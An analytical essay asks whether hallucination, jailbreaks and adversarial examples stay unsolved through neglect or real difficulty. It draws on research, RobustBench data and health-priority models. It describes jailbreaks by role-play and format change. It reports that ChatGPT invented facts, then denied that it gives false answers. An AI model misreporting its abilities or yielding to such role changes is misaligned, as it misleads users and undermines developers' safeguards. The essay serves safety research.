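# Underinvestment or Intractability: Why Known AI Safety Problems Remain Unsolved

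## The three problems and the two explanations

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have faults that their developers have known about for years. The models state falsehoods as fact (hallucinations), and users can talk them into answering requests that the developer wants them to refuse (jailbreaks). An older fault is that image-recognition systems misjudge pictures that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice (adversarial examples). All three problems still occur in 2026, and there are two broad explanations. One is underinvestment, where a problem persists because too little work goes into it, or because developers leave a known fix unused or won't pay for it. The other is intractability, where a problem persists because further work, at any realistic level, reduces it only slightly or slowly.

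Both explanations came up in an online discussion in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users had found ways around the chatbot's restrictions by the end of its first day. One commenter asked why it was taking so long to make models reliably avoid certain subjects and stop inventing answers. These problems did not look especially hard to the commenter, yet they had stayed largely unsolved for several years and had publicly embarrassed companies such as OpenAI. The commenter also asked why OpenAI hadn't at least trained ChatGPT to admit that it sometimes invents things, even if it was hard to stop it from doing so.

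Most of the replies were about difficulty. One person thought the question underrated how complex language is. They said a system has to sort texts by topic in order to avoid one, and that this problem was still some way from solved after decades of research. Another said that a few programmers were writing defences that the whole public could attack in ordinary speech. A third expected jailbreaks to be easier to fix than invented answers, though still challenging.

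But one of the longer replies agreed that both problems were hard and still put part of the blame on priorities. Its writer guessed that the questioner was overestimating how much research OpenAI had done and underestimating how many other tasks mattered more to its income. In the writer's view, OpenAI's models were not yet clever enough to earn much money, so it made commercial sense to concentrate on making them cleverer. The writer thought that training ChatGPT to admit when it had made something up would be fairly easy, and that nobody had done it because other work took priority. This was an informed guess about OpenAI's priorities.

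### The three problems

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. In the best-known demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The photograph looked unchanged to people, but an image classifier labelled it a gibbon.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer has tried to make it refuse. Jailbreaks are often very simple. In December 2022 a user asked ChatGPT for the average prices of gemstones, and it replied that it lacked the information. When the user told it to assume that it was a gemstone trader, it agreed to draw up a table of prices. That request was harmless, but similar changes of role or format also got ChatGPT to answer requests that OpenAI wanted it to refuse, such as how to start a car without its key.

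A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Around the same time, a user asked ChatGPT for a biography of the computer engineer Wei Dai. The biography credited him with founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded, and with helping to create the programming language C++. When the user brought up the institute, ChatGPT's reply included an apology and a promise to consult several sources in future. Its response to the next question acknowledged that it could not consult any sources, and it then produced a denial that it could give false answers.

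Adversarial examples and jailbreaks involve an opponent who searches for inputs that make the model fail and can change tactics when developers add a defence. Hallucination happens even when people ask ordinary questions in good faith, so developers trying to reduce it face a fixed target, at least in principle.

### How developers train and guard a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Most of its abilities come from this stage, and so does its tendency to make things up. Where a biography would give a birthplace, the best prediction is a plausible birthplace, and the training objective does not favor "I don't know" instead.

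Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers that people have written. According to one of the replies in 2022, this can make hallucination worse. If the example answers contain facts that the model didn't pick up in pretraining, they train it to assert things it has no information about.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers can use this stage to teach refusals. They could also use it to teach the chatbot to abstain, or say that it doesn't know instead of guessing, if they penalised false statements heavily and admissions of ignorance lightly. But a commenter who had worked on the original method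 noted in 2022 that a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, not by how much, and that a model can't learn when to abstain unless the training signal includes the size of the difference.

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, which is called a false positive. Some of these errors occur because the same request can come from people with different intentions. For example, someone who claims to own a chemical plant and asks which chemicals thieves might steal to make drugs could be a conscientious manager or a thief.

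*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two general reasons why safety training fails to stop jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives, where the model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals. A chatbot learns to follow instructions and play roles, but it also learns to refuse some requests, and a well-chosen role brings these into conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, where safety training does not extend to an area in which the model is capable. For example, a model that refuses a plain question about stealing a car may answer when asked for a poem about it.

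A commenter in the 2022 discussion had suggested a mechanism that fits the poem. Pretraining spreads an ability widely through the network, but fine-tuning suppresses it only when people ask in the usual way, so a person who tries several other ways will sooner or later succeed. The commenter admitted that nobody could check this by looking inside the model, and Wei and colleagues also present their two reasons as hypotheses. If Wei and colleagues are right, developers can shrink the mismatch by paying for broader training data, but the conflict between helpfulness and refusal will remain for as long as they want both.

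### Forms of underinvestment

In the simplest form of underinvestment, few people have researched a problem, and it would shrink if more did. ChatGPT's failure to admit that it invents things is an example, if the commenter who called it easy to fix was right.

In other cases the research exists but developers don't use it. The clearest example is an unapplied fix, a defence that some developers already run and others could adopt at a similar cost. Suppose one company uses a safeguard classifier to screen questions about dangerous pathogens, while a rival sells an equally capable model without one. A jailbreak that works only on the rival's model would be poor evidence that jailbreaks are hard to stop.

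Developers may also know of a fix but choose not to use it because of its drawbacks. These drawbacks, called the price of safety or alignment tax, can include refused harmless requests, extra computing, expense and delay. For example, a chatbot that answered only when it was at least 95% sure would make few errors. But it would also withhold answers it was 80% sure of, which would be right four times out of five, and many users would prefer to have them.

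Fixing a safety problem can make a model so much less useful that a developer's refusal to fix it looks reasonable. In June 2026 a dispute broke out over a jailbreak that involved computer security. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a weblog about AI, quotes a defence of the prompts. According to this passage, the prompts worked because they asked the model to fix bugs, explain the fixes and test them, and removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing software. The passage is advocacy, and it denies that anyone had bypassed a guardrail. If its account is right, a developer could end the problem at once, but only by making the model less useful to people who defend computer systems.

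### Forms of intractability

Sometimes there is a proven limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper, traces hallucination to errors in binary classification, the task of sorting statements into true and false. The paper argues that if a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure in pretraining will produce hallucinations. A stranger's birthday, for example, follows no pattern that a model could work out from other things it has learned.

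This limit concerns pretrained models, and a chatbot that abstained whenever it was in doubt would state few of the errors. Under the 95% rule, even a model with perfect knowledge of its own uncertainty would be wrong on up to one answer in twenty. A stricter threshold would lower that figure but leave more questions unanswered. The arithmetic rules out a model that answers everything and never errs, so developers have to choose how many questions to leave unanswered to reduce errors.

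More often, nobody has proved the problem unsolvable, but no known method works. Missing knowledge is the part of a problem that no known method can remove without unacceptable sacrifices. For jailbreaks, it may be how to make a model's refusals generalize as widely as its abilities. This form of intractability is easy to confuse with neglect, since a method can be missing because hardly anyone has looked for it. How long a problem has lasted doesn't show which explanation is right. Separating them requires tests that examine what effort people have made and what it produced.

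The remaining form is a need for sequential time: research time that extra people cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before. Work against an opponent often has this shape. Researchers build a defence, attackers break it, and only then do the researchers learn what to build next. A simple formula shows the effect. Let *S* be the sequential part of the work, *P* the part that people can share out, and *n* the factor by which the workforce grows. The time to completion is then

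*T* = *S* + *P*/*n*.

Take a problem, as an illustration, that would occupy the present workforce for 36 months, half of it sequential. Ten times as many people would finish in 18 + 1.8 = 19.8 months. A hundred times as many would still need a little over 18. (The formula is generous, because it assumes that new people are as useful as the old ones from their first day.)

### What hangs on the answer

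In AI safety, a "warning shot" is a public failure of an AI system that alarms everyone but falls short of catastrophe. Such a warning now seems more plausible than it did in older arguments about AI risk, which often assumed that a dangerous system would appear safe until it was too late to act. Companies replace their models frequently, and the models are very good at some things and poor at others, so a clumsy and visible failure is easier to imagine. Such a failure might also persuade governments to accept rules they would reject today.

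The value of a warning depends on why the problem remains unsolved. If the cause is neglect, a warning followed by a surge may be enough. A surge is a large, sudden increase in the people, money and computing given to a problem, usually after a crisis. Developers would apply the fixes they had left unused, accept sacrifices that had seemed too great a month earlier, and hire more people. If the cause is difficulty, developers may not be able to fix the problem in time even if they notice the danger early. In the 36-month illustration, a warning one year before the danger would come too late at any level of spending.

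A company that calls a problem unsolvable when it has only declined to fund a solution escapes pressure that would have worked. The opposite mistake is to treat a real difficulty as negligence and demand a fix that doesn't exist. Willison feared something close to this in June 2026. After months of hearing that models able to craft cyberattacks were uniquely dangerous, he thought, non-technical decision-makers looked ready to ban any model that could help secure code.

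It is also unclear how well today's problems predict later ones. A commenter in 2022 argued that OpenAI had acted sensibly in releasing ChatGPT with weak protections, because the forbidden information could be found with a web search and the harm was small. If so, the jailbreaks of that period are weak evidence about what developers could achieve when much more was at stake. Conversely, another commenter warned that once jailbreaks were mostly fixed, people might conclude that aligning far more capable systems would be just as manageable, even though the fix would not support that conclusion.

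### When both explanations hold

Both explanations can be true of one problem, and hallucination is probably the best example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucination originates for statistical reasons and persists because of how the field grades its models. Under a common scheme, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining. The paper proposes changing the scoring of established benchmarks, the standard tests that dominate the public rankings, instead of adding new tests for hallucination. Rewriting a scoring rule isn't technically hard, but it requires agreement, because a developer whose model abstained under the old rules would fall in the rankings.

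Other parts of the problem are harder to attribute to difficulty or neglect alone. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, contrasts hallucination with programming, where automatic tests show almost immediately whether a model's code works. Checking a claim about a historical figure takes a human expert or a model that searches the web, and Goodfire considers both too slow and costly to supply rewards at the scale that reinforcement learning requires. Whether this counts as difficulty or neglect depends on how much spending on such checks one considers realistic.

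A commenter in the 2022 discussion offered the "wild" speculation that about a hundred times as much human feedback, with careful attention to what it rewarded, would be plenty to make the models of the day express their uncertainty accurately. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of web searches, had used only around 20,000 human comparisons, while GPT-3 was pretrained on some 300 billion fragments of text. A hundredfold increase would mean about two million comparisons, which would be expensive to collect, but a large company could afford it.

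The same commenter pointed out that people make mistakes when they judge complicated answers, and each mistake rewards the model for an answer that is convincing but false. More feedback of the same quality would make this part of the problem worse. Money would still help, because it could pay for better-qualified judges who would catch some of these errors. But developers don't yet have a way to check answers that no available expert can assess.

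## How to tell neglect from difficulty

Suppose that one in five attempted jailbreaks succeeds against a chatbot. That figure alone doesn't reveal whether the developer has been careless. It depends on what anyone knows how to do about jailbreaks, and on how much the developer would have to give up to do it. Let

*F*(*E*, *p*)

be the lowest failure rate that anyone knows how to reach, where *E* is all the effort that people have put into the problem so far and *p* is the price of safety that a developer accepts. *F* falls as either of them rises. A product on the market can also do worse than *F*, if its developer doesn't use what others have learned.

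### Three parts of the gap

The gap between a deployed model's failure rate and the rate that safety requires has three parts. The first is unapplied fixes, which account for the difference between the deployed rate and the best rate any developer reaches at the same price. The second is the further reduction a developer could achieve by accepting the highest tolerable price. The third is missing knowledge, which accounts for the remaining gap. The first two are underinvestment by definition, but missing knowledge could be due to either neglect or difficulty.

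People will disagree about what is tolerable. A developer might object to a system that refuses one harmless request in fifty, while a regulator might accept it. LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by making a system safe and has no reason to deploy an unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its performance, so a safe version is functionally impossible. A fix that does this should be classed as missing knowledge, even though it exists on paper. The entry also credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing between paying the tax and reducing it. Reducing it takes research, so a developer's refusal to pay can be partly due to the difficulty of that research.

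The cost of a safeguard also depends on how a developer applies it. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a forum post, suggests keeping expensive safeguards for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. For example, a safeguard that makes a task ten times as expensive would raise the total cost by only 9% if it applied to one task in a hundred. But the developer would have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, which is often the hard part.

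In 1996 a committee under the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a similar split to set priorities for health research. *Overlooked opportunities for investing in health research and development* (Fraser, 2000) describes how the committee divided the burden of a disease into four parts: what current measures already prevent, what better use of those measures could prevent, what existing methods could prevent only at too high a cost, and what no existing method can prevent. The committee recommended research on health systems for the burden that better use could prevent, research on cheaper alternatives where existing methods were too expensive, and research on new treatments where no method existed.

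Fraser's example of pneumonia shows how a problem can move between these categories. Researchers were testing a new type of vaccine that might protect very young children, though probably at a price that many countries could not justify for some time. If it worked, many cases of pneumonia would go from impossible to prevent to too expensive to prevent. Similarly, a breakthrough on jailbreaks may at first produce a safeguard that developers refuse to pay for.

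### Percentage points and factors

In this example with invented figures, a deployed model fails 20% of the time. The best developer working at the same price gets the failure rate down to 8%. The best known methods would get it down to 2% at the highest tolerable price, but safety requires 0.1%.

| Part of the gap | Failure rate (invented) | Percentage points | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapplied fixes | 20% to 8% | 12 | 2.5 |
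| Price not accepted | 8% to 2% | 6 | 4 |
| Missing knowledge | 2% to 0.1% | 1.9 | 20 |
| Whole gap | 20% to 0.1% | 19.9 | 200 |

Fixes the developer hasn't applied account for about 60% of the gap in percentage points, so a critic could fairly blame the developer. But missing knowledge accounts for most of the gap when it is measured as a ratio, because known methods can cut the rate tenfold at most, and someone still has to find a way to cut it by another factor of 20.

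The right measure depends on how failures do harm. If the failures are hallucinations and users ask a million questions, applying the unused fixes would prevent 120,000 false answers, while finding the missing knowledge would prevent only 19,000. If each false answer does about the same harm, percentage points are the better measure.

Factors matter more when an attacker can retry. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *F*, the attacker needs 1/*F* attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

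1 − (1 − *F*)^*k*.

At a failure rate of 20%, an attacker needs five attempts on average. Applying the known fixes without accepting more drawbacks lowers the rate to 8% and raises the average to 12.5 attempts, which would hardly deter a patient attacker. Accepting the greatest tolerable drawbacks lowers the rate to 2% and raises the average to 50. Someone who tries 100 times is almost certain to succeed at 8% and still has an 87% chance at 2%, but the chance drops to about 10% at 0.1%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, can reuse it and stop searching, while a developer can limit the number of tries by closing accounts after a few blocked requests.

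Another drawback of percentage points, which also affects the health model, is that the categories can total more than 100%. Hacking and Cleary (2016), in *Setting priorities in health research*, noticed this problem in the WHO committee's categories. If 30% of patients already receive treatment, and better efficiency and expensive methods might each extend it to another 60%, the total is an impossible 150%. They propose calculating the second gain from the burden that remains after the first, and suggest that such flaws may explain why the model has remained largely unused.

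The size of each part then depends on which defence is adopted first. In the invented example, if the developer starts with the costly safeguard, it cuts the rate by a factor of 4, from 20% to 5%, and the cheap fix then cuts it by a factor of 2.5, to 2%. Price now accounts for 15 percentage points of the drop and unapplied fixes for only 3. The factors are the same in either order if the two defences work independently, but not if they stop mostly the same attacks.

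### The slope of progress

One can test whether missing knowledge is neglected or intractable by holding the price fixed and measuring how quickly the failure rate falls as effort accumulates. In a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argues that research fields tend to have logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. The argument assumes that a field contains many separate problems, whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and is mostly unrelated to their value. Researchers solve the easy ones first. Solving all the problems at the next level of difficulty takes several times as much work and produces about the same benefit.

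If breakthroughs also multiply, so that two which would each halve the failure rate together cut it to a quarter, each doubling of effort lowers the rate by a constant percentage. (Cotton-Barratt uses this reasoning to explain why manufacturing costs fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles.) As a formula,

*F* = *A* × *E*^(−*b*),

where *A* is a constant and *b* is the slope. Doubling the effort multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−*b*).

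In the invented example, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of 20. If each doubling of accumulated effort halves the rate, that takes 4.3 doublings, or 20 times the effort so far. If each doubling cuts the rate by 30%, it takes about 340 times the effort so far. At 5% per doubling, it takes 58 doublings, which no surge in effort could achieve. A twentyfold increase may be realistic for a field of 30 researchers but not for one with tens of thousands, so judging whether a problem is neglected requires knowing both the slope (how much each doubling cuts the failure rate) and how much work has already been done.

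Progress has to be plotted against effort, because plotting it against time can make it look better than it is. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of US drug approvals, which have followed a roughly straight line over time even though the resources spent on them grew exponentially. So each new drug has taken more resources than the one before.

In his companion essay, Cotton-Barratt says the formula does not apply to fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest, because progress there comes in a jump. He also warns that it can break down near the beginning or end of a field. Early returns may be unusually high, so a young field's first results can make the remaining work look easier than it is.

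### What each test can and cannot settle

One test is to compare developers. If two models are about equally capable and useful but one fails far more often under the same attacks, its developer has probably not applied an available fix. But a fair benchmark is hard to choose, as Hacking and Cleary's work on tuberculosis in South Africa illustrates. They estimated the burden that no existing method could prevent by combining the lowest severity per case, from Kiribati, with the lowest number of cases per head, from Monaco. By this measure, only 0.009% of South Africa's burden could not be prevented. However, no country had achieved both figures, and Hacking and Cleary acknowledge that climate and other conditions may affect the results.

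Their estimate for efficiency has a similar weakness. After adjusting for purchasing power and outcomes, they found that Namibia had the lowest cost per patient, about a twenty-seventh of South Africa's, and inferred that better efficiency could avert 96.3% of the burden. Yet Namibia also had the most tuberculosis per head of any country in their data. It would be the same kind of mistake to take the best score on each type of attack from a different chatbot, or to take the lowest failure rate from a chatbot that refuses half of all harmless requests. *Assessing the impact of health-care access*, a study of low back pain, uses one real country, Iceland, to represent the best routine care, and separately estimates what full use of the most effective treatment would achieve. That comes closer to separating what others already do from what they could do by spending more.

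If all developers do equally badly, the comparison reveals little, because they may all be neglecting the same problem.

The most direct test is whether targeted effort works. If a team spends a year on one kind of failure and cuts it tenfold at about the same price, that failure wasn't intractable. But the result may not last. Fraser criticised the WHO model for concentrating on the remaining disease and neglecting control measures that might not be sustainable. A defence against jailbreaks can likewise lose its effect once attackers adapt, so the fair figure is the failure rate after they have had time to adapt.

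Disappointing results from targeted effort are also hard to interpret. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post on rough estimates of this kind, warns that a particular approach may be able to solve only a small part of a problem, even with unlimited money. If more effort brings little progress, that may reflect the limits of one approach while another goes untried. *Against neglectedness* objects to judging causes by their marginal returns because some projects bring little benefit until all the pieces are in place. In AI safety, for example, a half-finished proof that a model is secure may protect nobody.

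A problem may also shrink because models are improving generally. If a new model hallucinates less than the last one and nobody worked on hallucination in between, the problem can evidently be reduced. But developers usually add safety training and new data along with general improvements, which makes the causes difficult to separate. Even if general improvement were clearly the cause, that would show only that waiting helps, and targeted work might have brought the same gain years earlier.

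There is some theory on both sides. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a law that splits the tax into a part that can't be reduced, which depends on the structure of the data, and a part that vanishes as a model's dimension grows. If the law describes real systems, larger models could lower the tax of some safeguards without further safety research. However, *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems that one solution settles permanently from ongoing problems such as computer security, where each advance in technology gives attackers new openings. For an ongoing problem, the acceptable failure rate may fall as fast as the actual one. Jailbreaks may well be an ongoing problem if Wei and colleagues are right that capabilities can spread into areas that safety training doesn't reach.

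Repeated failure by well-funded teams is stronger evidence of difficulty than the age of a problem. It is strongest when the teams had good reason to succeed, tested their work against serious opponents, and tried different approaches, because repeated failures of one idea add little evidence. It also matters how much of the money went to the problem itself, since a large company can have a large safety budget and spend almost none of it there. The opposite error is to overlook earlier failures. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* notes that others may have already tried and abandoned an approach that looks new.

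Impossibility theorems are easy to misread as decisive evidence that a problem is intractable. A typical theorem proves that each method in some class fails on at least one input, and it does not apply to methods outside that class. The argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for instance, does not rule out a chatbot that abstains when in doubt.

A failure can exist without mattering in practice. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Programmers still prove that particular programs stop, because they can write programs to make the proof possible and reject those they can't analyse. A worst-case limit may depend on inputs that nobody would send, or that an attacker would need centuries of computing to find. The size of the limit matters too. In the invented example, safety requires a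 failure rate of 0.1% or lower, so a proof that the rate can never drop below 0.01% would be harmless, but a proof that it can never drop below 1% would rule out every method the theorem covers.

Worst-case theorems do deserve more weight for jailbreaks and adversarial examples, where an opponent is looking for the worst case, than for hallucination.

### Tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, has its own measures of difficulty and neglect. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the original version around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative in late 2014. It breaks the good done by one extra dollar into three quantities:

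- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

When they are multiplied together, the percentages cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

Tractability is an elasticity, which in economics means the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls it solvability and measures it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Under the formula for the failure rate above, that fraction is 1 − 2^(−*b*), so tractability and the slope of progress can each be calculated from the other.

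Neglectedness determines how large a percentage increase a given amount of money or labour produces. One more researcher adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.01% to a field of 10,000. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, compares the roughly $300 billion that the world spends on global health each year with the less than $100 million it spends on factory farming. An extra dollar increases the factory-farming budget by a percentage more than a thousand times as large. What that increase achieves depends on tractability, and if tractability is close to zero, extra money will achieve little even on a neglected problem.

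Neglectedness is a weak guide by itself. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that, even with diminishing returns, money doesn't necessarily do more good where there is less of it. *Complications evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) argues that it is hard to infer from spending what opportunities remain, because returns diminish differently from one problem to another. A million dollars might fund all the best ideas in one field and barely begin the work in another. A later framework by Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how existing work affects the value of more work and also covers problems whose returns don't diminish.

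*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns that people carelessly apply the argument that tractability varies too little to matter much, especially to broad problems that nobody knows how to approach. The post finds the argument itself sound: a problem ten times less tractable than usual would need ten doublings of resources, or about a thousand times as much, to make the progress that one doubling normally brings, and few solvable problems seem that bad. People may also define a problem broadly but count only some of the work on it. For example, someone who compared the harm from all misuse of AI with the number of people studying jailbreaks would leave out the security engineers, police and moderators who also reduce that harm.

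### When difficulty causes neglect

Researchers choose what to work on, and they avoid problems that look hopeless. Low effort on a problem may therefore be a result of its difficulty, in which case it is not evidence that underinvestment is why the problem remains unsolved.

80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists believe this is very hard. *Priorities for Global Research and Development of Interventions*, a chapter by Bloom, Michaud and colleagues, opens with J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them."

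Comparisons between problems can also mislead. If researchers favor easier problems, those problems will show both more effort and more progress, and an observer who ignores the difference in difficulty will overestimate how much progress extra effort produces. A better comparison would use cases where effort changed for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a new law, a bequest or a public embarrassment.

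*Neglectedness is not enough* argues that neglect is a useful sign only when its cause is independent of a problem's relevance and tractability. Academics would quickly gain recognition for progress on subjects such as forecasting and institutional decision-making, and institutions would benefit from using the results, so the post concludes that the neglect of these subjects seems to reflect intractability. That conclusion is hasty, because rewards can fail to produce progress for other reasons, but asking who would benefit from a solution is a sensible first step.

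A developer whose chatbot stopped hallucinating would probably win customers, so pure neglect is a less plausible explanation for why the problem persists. But benchmarks that reward guessing give developers a reason to leave hallucination unsolved, regardless of how hard it is to fix. Much of the harm from jailbreaks falls on people who never bought the product, so a developer could neglect the problem and lose little, even if it were tractable.

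Researchers can also be wrong about which problems are hopeless. If everyone believes a problem is intractable, nobody tries to solve it, and the lack of progress seems to confirm the belief. 80,000 Hours notes that a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think, so the first attempts are also valuable for what they reveal. A few small teams trying different approaches could test the belief with little funding, but even if they all failed, a larger effort might still solve the problem.

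## Adversarial examples: much research and slow progress

Of the three problems, adversarial examples are the strongest case for intractability. The task is easy to state, a computer can test a defence automatically, and researchers have worked on it for more than ten years. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk for people who work on AI alignment, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini counts over nine thousand papers and sees very limited progress. If that many papers achieved so little, more work of the same kind probably won't achieve much either. But the count is good evidence of intractability only if the papers were serious attempts and tried more than one idea.

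### Training against an attacker

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attacker has already altered. As a formula, the developer looks for

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*_*θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], where no pixel of *δ* exceeds 8/255.

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f*_*θ* the network with weights *θ*, and *δ* the alteration. The loss, *L*, rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. The attacker picks the alteration that maximises the loss, and the developer picks the weights that minimise this worst-case loss on average. The limit of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, or about 3%.

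Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a common recipe:

1. Start from a random alteration within the limit.
2. Work out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and move each one by 2/255 in that direction.
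3. Pull back any pixel that has gone past 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Update the weights so that the network does better on the altered image.

Each round of the attack requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training also has to restart the attack from scratch each time it returns to an image, because the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer be the worst.

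Some of this computation is avoidable. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) tested attacking only a quarter of the images in each batch, choosing those the network was closest to getting wrong. This roughly halved the computation used for attacks, and the network got 40.25% of attacked images right, compared with 38.02% with the full method. The experiment was small, though, and both scores are far below the record.

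### The record on one test

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks defended networks on fixed tests. Its longest list uses the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed on more images.

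The table shows the highest robust accuracy anyone had reached by each year and the same network's accuracy on unaltered images. The 2018 figure comes from RobustBench's early leaderboard.

| Year | Best robust accuracy so far | Ordinary accuracy of that network |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 66.56% (no new record) | 92.23% |
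| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

For comparison, an undefended network on the list scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. People would get about 90% of the attacked images right, by an estimate from Bartoldson and colleagues, who also hold the 2024 record. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found nothing newer than 2024 on the leaderboard in July 2026. (Bunzel credits a rival method, *MeanSparse* (2024), with 75.28%, but the table by Croce and colleagues gives it 73.10%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists Bartoldson's network as first.)

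Robust accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the first two years and by only 8 in the next four. Carlini says the early trend made him fairly optimistic, because extending it would have put accuracy at around 90% by the time of his talk.

These figures allow a crude estimate of the rate of progress. In late 2020 RobustBench put the literature at more than 2,000 papers, and about four years later Carlini put it at over nine thousand. The literature therefore doubled a little more than twice while the failure rate fell from 34.1% to 26.3%, a relative drop of about 11% per doubling. At that rate, reaching the human level would take more than eight further doublings, or over 300 times as many papers. This estimate is very rough, since the two counts may not cover the same kinds of paper, but an ordinary increase in research would look sufficient only if the estimate were too high by a large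 factor.

However, missing knowledge explains only part of the gap. An undefended network fails on every image under attack, and anyone can download a defended one that fails on 26.3%. Defended networks are less accurate on ordinary images, and developers who reject them for that reason are underinvesting if the loss is tolerable. Bunzel compared 41 defended CIFAR-10 networks with undefended networks of the same design and found that the defended ones lost 7.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on average. A developer might well refuse that loss for a photo-sorting app and accept it for a system that screens luggage.

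The last 26.3% is also worse than it sounds, because an attacker who can choose the picture can pick one of those images, and AutoAttack has already found a working alteration for each of them.

### Whether more computing would be enough

One reply to the slow progress is that nobody had spent enough. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from its size and training data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial images. The images came from seven generator settings that differed in quality. A simplified form of their main formula is

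*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. In the full version, *B* and *E* also depend on the quality of the images. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but *E* remains however much anyone spends. The formula also predicted the results for two generator settings that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

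The study found that earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their training budgets. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same amount of computing, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. With a larger budget, the researchers reached 73.71%. So earlier researchers could have gained a few percentage points by planning their training better.

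Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would climb slowly and level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times as much computation as their own record network, which needed a little over 10^21 operations.

That forecast extrapolates far beyond its data, and it assumes the same training method, the same family of networks and an unlimited supply of perfect artificial images. It is good evidence that scaling up this form of adversarial training won't solve the problem, but much weaker evidence about methods not yet invented. The study calls for better algorithms and network designs.

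The estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, also needs to be treated with caution. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network, and the estimate assumes that people would get all the other images right. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not people. The researchers judged 727 of the labelled images invalid, because the alteration had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else, so part of the network's apparent failure is a fault in the test.

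Removing those images makes the test fairer and raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The gap in percentage points hardly changes, but the network now fails nearly six times as often as people do, up from less than three times, so the remaining problem looks harder.

Some of the same researchers have since tried using the computing at a different stage, when a model reasons at length before answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) studies such models and still describes CIFAR-10 robustness as unsolved. Earlier work had found that longer reasoning helped against text attacks but did little against altered images. The success rate of image attacks on one OpenAI model fell from 46% to 39% at the highest reasoning setting shown.

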